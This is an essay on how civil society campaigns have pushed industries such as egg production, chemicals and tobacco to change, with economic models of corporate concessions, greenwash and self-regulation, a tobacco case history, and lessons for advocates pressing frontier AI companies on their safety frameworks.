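# How civil society campaigns have changed risky industries, and what AI safety advocates can learn from them

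## What a civil society campaign is and how to judge its results

A civil society campaign is an organised effort by groups outside government and business to change what a company or an industry does. Campaigns have pressed tobacco firms over marketing, food firms over ingredients and the treatment of animals, chemical firms over pollution, and drug firms over prices and safety. Some companies made lasting changes, some made promises but gradually returned to their old practices, and some responded only with publicity. Groups worried about artificial intelligence now use many of the same methods on the companies that build it, and would benefit from knowing which older campaigns are worth copying.

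The World Bank's definition of civil society, reproduced in the World Economic Forum's *Who and what is 'civil society?'* (2018), includes trade unions, religious bodies, professional associations and foundations, as well as the non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that most people think of first. This breadth matters because some of these groups have members who work for the companies they want to change, and employees such as engineers have a kind of leverage that outside protesters lack.

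The economists Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, reduce a campaign to a demand, a reward that the activists promise if the target agrees, and a harm that they threaten if it refuses. The demand, or ask, may be a single change, such as an end to buying eggs from caged hens, or several changes together. According to *Corporate Campaigns*, a study for animal advocates, adding changes to an ask could do more good, but it also costs the company more and makes the ask harder to explain to the public and to the executives who must decide. A concession is a company's public agreement to some or all of the ask, which the company may or may not carry out.

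### How outsiders reach a company

Economists use the term private politics for attempts to change a company's conduct through direct pressure rather than through government. *Going Head to Head* (Baron, 2003) contrasts it with the older approach of lobbying for a law. Campaigners often do both, and they look for whoever has power over the company.

| Who has a hold on the company | What they can do to it | Tactics that reach them |
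|---|---|---|
| Customers | Buy from a rival, think worse of the brand | Boycott, petition, ranking |
| Business buyers | Drop a supplier, write conditions into contracts | Negotiation, ranking, protest at the buyer's own premises |
| Investors | Vote against management, sell their shares | Shareholder proposal, ranking |
| Staff | Object, strike, resign, speak to the press | Petition, open letter |
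| Regulators | Investigate, fine, write rules | Petition, formal complaint |
| Courts | Award damages, order a change, force documents into the open | Lawsuit |
| Voters | Block a site, back a new law | Local ballot, petition |

Two tactics can work without any of these intermediaries. Campaigners can negotiate with management. They can also use disruptive protest, such as a sit-in or a blockade of deliveries, to harm the business in the hope that management will decide resisting is worse than giving in.

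Pressure through customers is the most famous route and the most limited. Baron notes that a boycott works where people can easily switch brands, as with petrol, but has little effect on a firm that sells machine tools to other firms. This is one reason campaigners turned to business buyers. A value chain campaign presses a company through the firms it trades with. In a later paper, *Self-Regulation and the Market for Activism* (2016), Baron writes that this tactic exposed a large new set of firms to pressure.

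Timing matters a lot in campaigns aimed at investors. Most shareholders vote by proxy well before the annual meeting, so a protest on the day comes too late to change the result. Fioretti, Saint-Jean and Smith found that NGO actions on the day of the meeting brought the NGO attention but had no effect on votes, while campaigns one to three months earlier raised support for related proposals.

Rankings are harder to classify. A group that publishes a table of companies from best to worst may be on friendly terms with all of them. But Thorbjørn Schiønning, a co-founder of the animal welfare group Anima International, counts a ranking as a form of escalation because it publicly shows which companies are lagging.

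Some companies concede to a campaign, while others run a counter-campaign to publicize their good works, which *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* lists among the usual responses. Still others act before a campaign targets them by adopting self-regulation, meaning rules that a company or industry sets for itself and may or may not enforce. Baron's 2016 paper treats much of this self-regulation as an effort to avoid becoming a target.

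### A test for promises that last

A durable commitment is a specific promise that outsiders check, that would harm the company to break, and that the company still keeps after public attention has moved on. A public-relations response is a statement, donation or programme that improves a company's image but does not change the criticised conduct.

Suppose a paint maker uses a solvent that damages its workers' lungs, and a union and a health charity ask it to stop. The company says it cares deeply about health, gives a million pounds to a lung hospital and appoints an advisory panel, but keeps using the solvent. This is a public-relations response. Suppose instead that the company promises to remove the solvent from every product at all four of its plants by the end of next year. The union chooses inspectors, who test the paint and publish the results, and retailers may cancel their contracts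 if a sample fails. Six years later, the charity has moved on to other work and journalists have long since stopped calling, but the samples are still free of the solvent.

A promise is specific if an outsider could tell whether the company had broken it. Besides being vague, a promise can shrink after it is made. Schiønning describes a large retailer that kept its cage-free pledge in name but quietly reduced what it covered. His group noticed the change because its staff knew such pledges in detail, and getting the original scope back took about nine months of correspondence.

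Third-party verification requires a body that the company does not control. Self-regulation often lacks one, though it doesn't always fail. Sharma, Teret and Brownell compared the food industry's pledges with the record of other industries, and they call self-regulation an abject failure in tobacco but more successful in forestry and marine fisheries. They proposed eight standards for such schemes, which suggests that their design matters a good deal.

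The penalty for breaking a promise can come from a law, a contract or a damaged reputation. Schiønning argues that campaigners should praise a concession as loudly as they can, because a company that has boasted of a promise will find it more embarrassing to drop. He also reports that hundreds of companies have missed their cage-free deadlines, apparently because they expect they can wait out any campaign that follows. A cancellation clause in a supply contract doesn't fade with public interest the way bad publicity does, so the source of a penalty deserves as much scrutiny as its size.

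An observer can judge the first three qualities on the day a company makes its promise, but the fourth takes years to judge. In a Stanford Social Innovation Review article on evaluating advocacy, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt borrow the term "policy durability" for the same quality in laws. Their US examples are sulphur dioxide permit trading, which survived strong early opposition, and the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which looked momentous but was gradually undone. Some scholars expect reforms to be undone in this way. The sociologists Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued that governments grant welfare concessions to quieten unrest and usually withdraw them once it subsides. Later researchers have tested this thesis many times without settling it.

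### Why credit is hard to assign

A company's promise can have all four qualities even if the campaign that asked for it did not cause it. Companies change for many reasons, and several often occur at once. After a plant explodes, a protest group, a new law and a worried insurer may all appear within a year. A substitute ingredient may get cheaper while consumers are already losing interest in the old one. To credit the campaign, we would have to know what the company would have done without it, which nobody can observe.

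In *Was It Worth the Effort?*, a review of research on the effects of social movements, Giugni (1998) writes that the field's main difficulty is showing that a movement caused a change. His example is very favorable to campaigners. In 1995, Shell decided not to sink the Brent Spar, an oil storage platform, within weeks of Greenpeace calling a boycott. Even here, Giugni writes, one cannot rule out in advance that a third party, perhaps a politician, caused the reversal. According to Baron, when the pressure on Shell was nearing its peak, the German economics minister announced that his ministry would join the boycott. Whether that counts as a separate cause or as one of Greenpeace's achievements depends on why the minister did it.

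Teles and Schmitt make a similar point with two American campaigns, one for health care reform and one for a limit on carbon emissions. Both had money, powerful allies and more than a decade of preparation. Congress passed health care reform, but the carbon limit never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think luck may account for most of the difference.

Counting concessions can overstate or understate what campaigns achieve. Campaigners pick targets that look likely to give in, so a high success rate may partly reflect their choice of targets. But a list of concessions leaves out companies that change their practices to avoid becoming targets. Baron compares this to the presidential veto. Although presidents veto few bills, Congress writes bills with the veto in mind, so the number of vetoes understates the veto's power.

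Investigators can reduce the uncertainty with process tracing, which means following a decision step by step and asking what each explanation predicts. *Evaluating advocacy* (Naeve, Fischer-Mackey and colleagues, 2017) recommends looking for certain evidence and unique evidence. Certain evidence must exist if the explanation is true, so failing to find it rules the explanation out. For example, if a campaign changed a company's mind, the managers must have known about the campaign before they decided. Unique evidence would be hard to explain in any other way, so finding it strongly supports the explanation. An example is minutes in which the board drops a product, cites the boycott and mentions no law or cost.

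### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic models can identify when giving in would be profitable for a company under stated assumptions, but they cannot show that any real company reasoned that way. Case histories give the order of events and sometimes the motives. Audits show whether companies did what they had promised, but usually not why. Statistical studies can estimate an average effect by comparing many targeted and untargeted companies, though hidden differences between the two groups could explain the result. Experiments come closest to proving cause because they assign pressure at random, but researchers can seldom randomize a whole campaign. Naeve and colleagues reviewed 56 impact evaluations of advocacy. All of them concerned efforts to change the behaviour of individuals or groups, and none dealt with advocacy for policy change.

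*Key Lessons From Social Movement History* (Harris, 2021) gives little weight to any single case history, because what worked in one setting may not work in another, and more weight to patterns that recur across different movements. It also found that the more successful movements tended to put less of their effort into campaigns against companies. This is a hint at most, because the set of movements was small and some of them, such as the campaign against slavery, had good reason to target legislatures.

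Collections of cases are also skewed because people write up victories more often than failures. The sociologist Fabio Rojas (2016), in *bias in social movement research*, distinguishes between the bias toward studying movements that managed to mobilise and the bias toward studying those that got what they wanted. Baron suspects that a full record would show that most boycotts fail.

Research on campaigns against governments shows most clearly how missing failures can distort findings about success. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) drew on 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and concluded that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reran the analysis. He reasoned that failed nonviolent campaigns are the most likely to go unrecorded, because violence and victory both attract attention.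 An earlier search for overlooked cases in South America had found thirteen, eleven of them nonviolent, and only three of those eleven had succeeded, though Chenoweth replied that the search may have used different inclusion criteria. In Dworschak's simulations, adding one failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the book's main statistical findings. Similarly, well-known victories over companies can teach campaigners how a win happens, but they are a poor guide to how often campaigns succeed.

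### AI companies and what advocates ask of them

A frontier AI company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The California Assembly's analysis of SB 53, a state bill on AI safety, describes frontier models as the largest and most powerful systems, built with extraordinary amounts of computing power.

A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Typically the policy names a dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and commits the company to stronger safeguards once a model comes close to having it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with a framework in its review *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes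 the frameworks as measures that developers intend to take, so they began as self-regulation. That has partly changed with SB 53, now law, which according to CalMatters requires large developers to write, publish and carry out a framework. The first frameworks date only from September 2023, so there is little history on which to judge whether they last.

Many advocates ask for better frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an advocacy group's ranking of the companies, criticizes the frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. Other requests go to governments. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 staff from rival AI companies jointly urged Washington to support an international effort on the technical and governance sides of AI, but did not ask any company to slow down for the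 moment.

Advocates disagree about whether to bargain with AI companies. *Corporate campaigns work*, a proposal by Jamie Harris, urges AI safety groups to copy the animal movement, in which some groups negotiate while others protest. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to developing more powerful systems, is warier. One of its American organisers told Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that the lesson of climate campaigning is not to trust industry. The same article reports a fear of "safetywashing", in which AI companies use the work of safety advocates as cover while they carry on as before. Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, warns in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns* that campaigns themselves can easily end up rewarding companies for looking better when the aim was to make them better.

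## Economic models of why companies give in

Tyler Johnston worked on corporate campaigns at The Humane League, an animal welfare group, before he founded the Midas Project. He came to think that a company usually gives in when the expected cost of holding out is at least as large as the cost of doing what the campaigners ask. This is a guess from experience, and he grants that managers have other motives, including wanting to do the right thing. Still, he believes the rule explains most of the difference between companies that concede and companies that don't.

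The expected cost of holding out is the chance that the campaign does damage, multiplied by the size of the damage. This gives a concession test:

*chance of damage × size of damage ≥ cost of conceding*

Eggs make a good example because the cost of conceding is easy to work out. Bollard and Buckland (2025), in *Crunch time for cage-free*, put the extra cost of producing a dozen cage-free eggs in the US at 19 cents. A hypothetical restaurant chain that buys 10 million dozen a year and pays exactly that difference would spend an extra $1.9 million a year, or $9.5 million over five years. If its managers saw a 30% chance that a campaign would cost them $40 million in profit over the same period, holding out would have an expected cost of $12 million, so the chain would promise to switch. If they put the chance at 20%, the expected cost would be $8 million and they would refuse.

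Managers have to guess both numbers on the left. Johnston lists bad press, staff morale, relations with business partners and future regulation among the factors. The cost of conceding is usually easier to estimate. For eggs it has a ceiling, but Johnston doubts that the same holds for an AI company that fears falling behind its rivals.

A supermarket may lose more than 19 cents a dozen by going cage-free. Bollard and Buckland found a Target store in Chicago selling its cheapest cage-free dozen for $4.69, which was $1.70 more than its cheapest caged dozen. In Michigan, which bans the sale of caged eggs, Target charged $2.99 for cage-free, the same as for caged eggs in Chicago. They suspect that supermarkets charge a high price for cage-free eggs because some shoppers will pay it. If three in ten shoppers do, a store that switched entirely to cage-free eggs at $2.99 would lose an average of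 51 cents a dozen from the lost premium and 13 cents from higher costs, or 64 cents in all. It could recover some of this by charging more for organic eggs, as stores in cage-free states do. But the loss may help explain why several large grocers have backed away from their pledges.

### Why a company may promise and then not deliver

A promise to change in several years' time costs almost nothing on the day a company makes it. The bill arrives at the deadline, when the company faces a different calculation. It keeps the promise if this deadline test holds:

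*chance of being caught × penalty ≥ cost still to be paid*

Suppose the restaurant chain has done nothing by its deadline, so the next five years of cage-free eggs would still cost it $9.5 million. The campaigners have moved on to other companies. The managers think there is a 20% chance that anyone will notice and start a new campaign, and they expect it to do less damage than the first, perhaps $20 million, because the story is old. The expected penalty is $4 million, which is less than the cost of the eggs, so the chain breaks its promise even though the original campaign was strong enough to win it.

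Different terms could have changed the result. If independent auditors published the chain's figures every year, the chance of being caught might rise to 90% and the expected penalty to $18 million. Interim targets would also help, because a chain that had already switched 60% of its eggs would have only $3.8 million left to pay, just under the $4 million expected penalty. Vague wording lowers the chance of being caught. Johnston observed that food companies happily promised to "strive" for animal welfare but were much more reluctant to promise to meet a named standard.

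Managers who foresee this will concede more readily. If they expect to break the promise, conceding costs them the $4 million expected penalty instead of the $9.5 million for eggs. A campaign that threatens an expected loss of $8 million is then enough to make them concede, though it would not be if they expected to keep the promise. Weak enforcement can therefore increase the number of promises that campaigners win while making each one worth less.

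### Choosing a target and an ask

Johnston's rule takes the campaign as given, but economists have also modelled how campaigners decide whom to target and how much to demand. In Baron's (2001) theory of private politics, activists have influence because the public might support their cause. Baron distinguishes three motives for responsible conduct: profit, altruism and a response to threats. These motives can look identical from outside the company.

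In Baron and Diermeier's model, a firm concedes if the promised reward and the threatened harm together are at least as large as the profit it would lose by conceding. Johnston's rule is the case with no reward. In the simplest version, the lost profit is proportional to the size of the demand, so the reward and harm that campaigners can bring limit how much they can demand. If switching costs the restaurant chain 19 cents a dozen, campaigners who can put $1.9 million a year at stake can ask it to switch all 10 million dozen. Campaigners who can put only $950,000 at stake should ask for 5 million.

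The model also explains why campaigns threaten more than they reward. Activists have to deliver a reward only if the target concedes and carry out a threat only if it refuses, so a threat is likely to use few resources against a firm that will probably concede. If rewards and threats take equal resources to deliver and there is an 80% chance that the firm is the kind that responds, the best campaign contains four times as much threat as reward. Rewards also make the criticised business more profitable, which could attract investment to it.

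According to the model, activists prefer a target that is responsive, easy to campaign against and likely to find it hard to fight back. Jesse Jackson's dispute with the brewer Anheuser-Busch in 1982 shows what happens when the target can easily fight back. Jackson, a civil rights leader, argued that because black customers bought 15% of the company's beer, black-owned businesses should account for 15% of its bank deposits, wholesalers and purchases. He threatened a national boycott. The company looked vulnerable because beer drinkers can easily change brands, but Baron describes a firm with a record it could defend, including $10 million already deposited in minority-owned banks. It sent Wayman Smith, a black member of its board, to hold press conferences in the cities where Jackson was appearing. In September 1983, after meeting the chairman, Jackson put his criticism down to "a failure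 of communication".

In Baron and Diermeier's model, a campaign's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of its strength and the firm's resistance. Its strength is the harm it can do multiplied by its public support. If the two sides are equally strong, the campaign has an even chance. If the firm then doubles its resistance, the chance falls to one in three.

A threat also has to be believable. Once a firm has refused, carrying out the threat costs the activists money and gains them nothing from that firm. Following through makes sense only if they will face other firms later, so groups that campaign repeatedly have more reason to do it. In the model in *NGO Activism* (Fioretti, Saint-Jean and Smith, 2026), a group gains credibility as shareholders watch what it does. A new group does best with visible protests on the day of the annual meeting, and it switches to earlier and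 quieter pressure once people take it seriously.

Firms fear that conceding will invite another demand. Baron and Diermeier show that a firm fights if activists cannot commit to leaving it alone once it cooperates, and that a responsive firm concedes immediately if they can. The deadline test means that campaigners need firms to believe both that they will stay away if the firm keeps its word and that they will come back if it doesn't. A group that always moves on to the next company convinces firms only that it will stay away.

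A campaign can also change firms that it never targets. If activists are choosing among several firms, each firm wants to look slightly better than the others. Baron and Diermeier compare the result to an auction in which firms bid to be left alone. This competition gives the firms a reason to cooperate on an industry code instead.

### Voluntary action to head off a law

Firms may also change voluntarily to avoid regulation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) adapts economists' models of how a firm keeps a competitor out of its market by making entry unprofitable. In this version, the "entrant" is the public, which has to pay to enter politics and win a law. Firms keep it out by making voluntary changes that leave it better off, so that a law is no longer worth the cost.

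Suppose a law would be worth $100 million to the public and campaigning for it would cost $30 million. If the industry first makes voluntary changes worth $71 million, the law would add only $29 million, which is less than the campaign would cost. The industry avoids the rest of the law, and the public gets $71 million instead of the $70 million it would have had left after paying for the campaign.

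This good result depends on people knowing what the voluntary changes are worth. If the changes are worth only $40 million but people think they are worth $71 million, they will give up a law that would have left them $30 million better off. Such mistakes seem plausible. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary programmes dissuaded voters, activists and officials from seeking stricter rules, with the strongest effect when every company in the industry joined. The public also loses if the industry drops its changes after the campaign for a law has disbanded, so the deadline test applies here too, with the threat of a law as the penalty.

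Delay can do harm even if the industry eventually acts. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2015) models a regulator that would prefer a firm to fix a problem itself, because writing and policing rules is expensive. If the firm couldn't regulate itself, the regulator would step in at once if the benefits justified the expense. Since the firm might act, the regulator waits, and the firm takes advantage by moving slowly. Activists end up worse off than if self-regulation had been impossible. Without a regulator, the option of self-regulation helps activists, because it gives them something to win.

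Oddly, regulation becomes more likely in this model when it is more expensive. A regulator facing a higher expense will wait even for a firm that is very unlikely to act soon. The firm therefore slows down, so the regulator is more likely to lose patience and regulate before the firm acts.

Egorov and Harstad treat a boycott as a war of attrition, which hurts both sides until one gives up. Customers go without a product they like, and the firm loses sales. Shell held out for about two months over the Brent Spar, while Citigroup held out from 2000 to 2004 against the Rainforest Action Network's campaign over the bank's loans to mining and logging companies. In Egorov and Harstad's model, a boycott makes voluntary change more likely if there is no regulator and public regulation more likely if there is one.

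Egorov and Harstad's model is of limited use for studying whether promises last, because it assumes that a firm that starts regulating itself can never stop. Its results therefore don't apply to the deadline test. If firms could reverse their decisions, activists would have less reason to end a boycott in return for a promise.

### Greenwash

Some companies respond to pressure by improving only what the public sees. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) defines the practice as disclosing good news about a company's environmental or social record while holding back the bad. What the company says is true but incomplete. One of the paper's examples is Royal Caribbean, which advertised its advanced wastewater treatment when only 3 of its 26 cruise ships had it. All three sailed in Alaska, where the law was strictest.

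In their model, managers can hide a bad result but cannot lie about it, and activists investigate any company that reports good news on one activity and says nothing about another. A company weighs its expected penalty against the most it could gain from a cleaner image. Suppose that gain is $10 million and the penalty is $20 million. With no chance of punishment, a company with one good and one bad result always greenwashes by reporting only the good one. At a 25% chance, the expected penalty is half the gain, and no company greenwashes every time, though some still do occasionally. At 50%, the expected penalty equals the gain and greenwashing stops.

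However, punishing greenwash may make some companies less open. A company with a poor reputation has good reason to publish everything, because good news helps it and bad news surprises nobody. A company with a good reputation gains little from good news and could lose a lot from bad news, so under pressure it may publish nothing. This complicates Schiønning's advice to praise concessions loudly, since some companies may prefer to keep quiet about theirs.

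Lyon and Maxwell point to BP, which won a mock prize for greenwash at the 2002 Earth Summit for its "Beyond Petroleum" advertising, while Exxon, an open sceptic about climate change, attracted less attention. Baron's history of the same two companies is less discouraging. In 2001, Greenpeace and other groups launched a boycott of Exxon Mobil's petrol stations in Britain because it would not accept that burning oil causes global warming, and their website contrasted Exxon with companies like BP. BP's green image also gave campaigners a standard to hold it to. In November 2002, after campaigners pressed it over drilling in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge, BP left the lobbying group trying to open the refuge.

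*The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (Work in Progress, 2016) found that scrutiny from civil society was a key factor in whether companies disclosed selectively, as the model would suggest. But Lyon had expected greenwashing to decline, and he told Princeton Alumni Weekly (*Lyon studies how major companies disclose information to the public*) that there had been an "explosion" of it. The article attributes this to a lack of clear standards of accountability. In the model's terms, the chance of punishment was too low. Some of the new greenwashing also consists of promises about the future, and an auditor can't check a promise about 2040 against results until then.

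### Free-riding and adverse selection in industry codes

When the public cannot tell the companies in an industry apart, they share a reputation, and a bad accident at one harms them all. This gives them a reason to adopt a common code of conduct, but also to leave the work to others.

Suppose an industry has ten equal firms, and each can spend $5 million on cleaner plants. Each firm's spending improves the industry's reputation by $20 million, shared equally, so a firm that acts alone pays $5 million and gets back $2 million. If all ten act, each pays $5 million and gets back $20 million, a net gain of $15 million. But a firm that spends nothing while the other nine act gains $18 million. If every firm free-rides in this way, nobody spends anything. A very large firm may be an exception. If the benefit is split by sales, a firm with half of the industry's sales would get back $10 million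 from its own $5 million, so it would act alone. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, suggest that Du Pont was in this position in the chemical industry.

If any company can join a code and nobody inspects the members, the code also appeals most to the worst performers, who have the most to hide. Economists call this adverse selection. Moral hazard arises after joining, when a member can benefit from the code's reputation without doing the work. King and Lenox describe such a code as a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike to outsiders. Membership can even help protect a company after an accident, because the company can argue that it was following accepted practice.

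Penalties would help with all of these problems, but antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another. The American nuclear industry got around this limit when its own inspection body twice passed its findings to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

Other scholars think codes can work without formal penalties. Chief executives may be embarrassed to look bad in front of their peers, and firms may adopt the code's values and learn from each other how to cut pollution more cheaply. These mechanisms should help the worst performers most, since they have the most to learn and face the most pressure. King and Lenox tested the two views on Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code. Members should cut their pollution faster than non-members if the optimists are right, and more slowly if the code mainly provides cover.

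### Predictions that evidence can test

| Prediction | Source | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies concede more often when the ask costs them little compared with the damage a campaign could do | Johnston's rule | Cheap and expensive asks succeed equally often |
| Companies break promises more often when nobody checks them and most of the cost is still to come | The deadline test | Companies keep checked and unchecked promises equally often |
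| Activists target vulnerable firms and demand more from them | Baron and Diermeier | Activists choose targets without regard to vulnerability |
| Firms that activists did not target improve after a campaign against a rival | Baron and Diermeier | Only the targeted firm changes |
| Firms do more voluntarily when a law looks likely | Maxwell and colleagues | Voluntary action does not vary with the threat of a law |
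| Boycotts lead to new rules where a regulator is active, and to voluntary change where none is | Egorov and Harstad | The presence of a regulator makes no difference |
| Scrutiny reduces greenwash but makes some good performers go quiet | Lyon and Maxwell | Greenwash is as common under scrutiny, or no good performers go quiet |
| Members of a code without penalties improve more slowly than non-members | One of King and Lenox's rival hypotheses | Members improve faster |

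## Case history: tobacco

Lawsuits have forced American cigarette companies to publish millions of pages of internal papers, so historians can often read a company's reasons for making a promise. This makes tobacco a good test of the models in the previous section. The history also runs from 1953 to the present, long enough to see which promises lasted.

### What the companies promised by themselves

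By 1953 several studies of patients had linked smoking to lung cancer, and researchers had produced tumours in mice with cigarette tar. That December the heads of the major American tobacco companies met and planned a joint response with the help of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. According to the US Surgeon General's review of fifty years of tobacco control, *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014), the industry for decades denied the harm, attacked the science and paid for research meant to draw attention away from cigarettes.

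In January 1954 the tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in newspapers across the country. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and promised to pay for research through a new committee. They kept the research promise for 44 years, until a legal settlement closed the committee's successor. But the industry controlled the committee, and its first scientific head publicly doubted the evidence against smoking. The companies kept the promise because it served them, and they went on selling and advertising cigarettes.

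The companies made a more serious-looking promise in April 1964, three months after a committee appointed by the Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, was proposing rules for cigarette adverts. In their new Cigarette Advertising Code, the companies agreed not to aim adverts at people under 21 or make unproven health claims. They gave an outside administrator, the former New Jersey governor Robert Meyner, the power to fine them up to $100,000. But any company could leave the code. In 1965 Congress barred the FTC from making new rules on cigarette advertising for four years. Lorillard left in 1966 and American Tobacco in 1967. This fits the prediction that voluntary action weakens when the threat of a law recedes, although the timing alone cannot prove that the companies reasoned this way.

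*Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, an article on the lessons of tobacco, cites a 1989 planning document prepared for a large British-based company. The document indicates that the companies knew their later voluntary agreements on pack labels and marketing didn't work. They promoted the agreements anyway, to head off binding rules and gain credibility with governments.

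Tobacco companies began running programmes to discourage teenage smoking in the 1980s. *Tobacco industry youth smoking prevention programs* (Landman, Ling and Glantz, 2002) analysed nearly 500 internal documents and concluded that the aim was to forestall laws that would restrict the industry. In one document from 1991, Philip Morris planned to judge its youth programmes by whether legislators introduced and passed fewer restrictions on its sales and marketing. The Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, also asked its lobbyists to rate the programmes as a legislative tool, according to *Tobacco industry youth anti-smoking programs designed to promote the industry, study shows* (2002), a summary by UCSF, where two of the researchers worked. The researchers found no sign that any company had checked whether fewer teenagers smoked.

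The lack of evaluations of the programmes' effect on teenage smoking counts against the companies. If they had wanted to cut teenage smoking, they would presumably have measured that effect, as they measured the effect on legislators in detail. The evaluations might exist among papers that the researchers didn't see, but the companies had good reason to produce them in court. *It doesn't seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*, a study of Philip Morris's later programme to help smokers quit, adds that the youth programmes gave the companies something to cite in their defence when smokers sued them. According to *Harmful Marketing*, the industry ran a campaign, supposedly aimed at parents, in states that were considering limits on marketing to the young.

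*Big Surprise* (2023), by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, cites a 2009 study which found that teenagers who remembered Philip Morris's "Think. Don't Smoke" adverts liked cigarette companies more and were less likely to rule out smoking in the next year. This is weaker evidence than the documents, because teenagers who were already drawn to smoking may have paid more attention to the adverts.

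### Free airtime and how the industry ended it

In the 1960s, a broadcaster that aired one side of a controversial public issue had to give time to the other side. The lawyer John Banzhaf wrote to the television network CBS, arguing that cigarette commercials presented one side of a controversy by making smoking look attractive and manly. CBS turned him down, so he complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licensed broadcasters. According to an account in the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy, the commission replied on 2 June 1967 that the CBS station carried five to ten minutes of cigarette commercials a day and that its programmes on smoking and health were not enough to offset them. Stations would have to give the other side free time, though not equal time.

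The FCC cited the 1965 law in its reasoning, according to the appeal court's opinion on Justia. The industry had accepted that law, with its mild warning label, to keep the FTC from regulating it. But the label showed that Congress thought smoking might be dangerous, and the FCC could use that to support its ruling. The FCC turned down broadcasters' requests to reconsider, and the courts upheld the ruling.

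The three main networks aired 1,300 anti-smoking messages in 1968. Cigarettes smoked per adult fell from 4,197 in 1966 to 3,969 in 1970, or about 5%. Economists disagree about how much of this decline the messages caused. *Changes in the Smoking-and-Health Environment*, a chapter of the Surgeon General's 1989 report, lists estimates ranging from no effect to a 14% cut in consumption. The study that found no effect attributed the fall to a delayed reaction to the 1964 report.

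Lewit, Coate and Grossman (1981), in *The Effects of Government Regulation on Teenage Smoking*, had better data than most studies. They used a national survey of 5,308 young people aged 12 to 17, a third of whom were interviewed before the free anti-smoking messages began. After adjusting for family background and cigarette prices, they found that teenage smoking was 3 percentage points lower while the messages ran. The gap was 5.2 points in the first year and about half that in the third. Each extra hour of television viewing was associated with a 1.1-point higher chance of smoking before the messages began, but only a 0.3-point higher chance while they were on the air. This suggests the messages had an effect, because an unrelated change in teenagers' attitudes would be less likely to weaken the link between television and smoking. However, the study had no comparison group that the messages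 could not reach.

In July 1969 Joseph Cullman, who chaired the Tobacco Institute's executive committee, told the Senate that the cigarette companies would stop broadcast advertising by September 1970 if Congress exempted their agreement from antitrust law. *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned* (Doron, 1979) explains that the offer made business sense because television commercials mostly moved smokers between brands, while the free anti-smoking messages persuaded people to smoke less. If the commercials ended, stations would no longer have to air those messages. The brokerage Smith, Barney had estimated in 1968 that ending broadcast advertising would raise that year's earnings per share by about 25% at R. J. Reynolds and more than 60% at two smaller firms.

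Congress banned broadcast cigarette advertising from January 1971, and free anti-smoking messages fell by almost 80%. Doron reports that cigarette sales fell by 2.6% a year while the messages ran, then rose by an average of 2.5% a year for five years. However, the fall is in sales per person and the rise is in total sales. The adult population was growing by around 2% a year, which accounts for most of the rise. Consumption per adult did go up after the messages ended, but it fell steadily after 1973. Lewit and colleagues estimated that the ban was neither more nor less effective than the messages at reducing teenage smoking.

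The companies also moved money into magazine advertising, where their spending rose from $62 million in 1970 to $152 million in 1976. In the years after the ban, a sample of major magazines cut their coverage of smoking and health by 65%. Campaigners in Congress celebrated the ban as a major victory, and it proved durable, but it also ended the measure that was hurting the companies most.

### Smoke-free rules, town by town

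In the early 1970s, local groups such as the Group Against Smoking Pollution began campaigning for the right to breathe clean air. There was little evidence yet that other people's smoke caused disease, and many non-smokers simply found it unpleasant. But even a small, uncertain risk was harder to accept when it fell on people who had not chosen it.

Arizona restricted smoking in some public places in 1973, and in 1977 Berkeley became the first city to limit it in restaurants. Both laws came before the Surgeon General concluded in 1986 that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer in healthy non-smokers. The number of communities with smoking restrictions almost quadrupled between 1985 and 1988, to more than 300. Congress banned smoking on short domestic flights in 1988 and on nearly all domestic flights two years later.

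Campaigners turned to towns partly because the industry was strong in state capitals. A company could send a few lobbyists to each legislature, but not easily to hundreds of town councils, where local volunteers knew the members. The industry responded by asking states to pass laws barring towns from making rules stricter than the state's.

These rules lasted, but it is less clear that they cut smoking. By 1989 three statistical studies had found less smoking where the rules were tighter, but none concluded that the rules were the cause. The researchers in one study thought that lower smoking rates had probably led to the rules, because places with fewer smokers could pass them more easily.

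### The leaked papers and the fight over immunity

In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told a congressional committee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The next month an anonymous sender delivered about 4,000 pages of documents from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson to Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco. In one of them, a 1963 memo, the company's top lawyer had written that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". The university put the documents online in 1995. Meanwhile, state attorneys general were suing the companies to recover what the states had spent on treating sick smokers, and they used the courts to obtain many more documents.

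On 20 June 1997 the companies and a group of attorneys general announced a deal that needed an act of Congress. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, accept regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), limit their advertising and pay penalties if teenage smoking did not fall on schedule. In return, Congress would bar class actions and punitive damages over the companies' past conduct, and cap their yearly payments in other cases at $5 billion.

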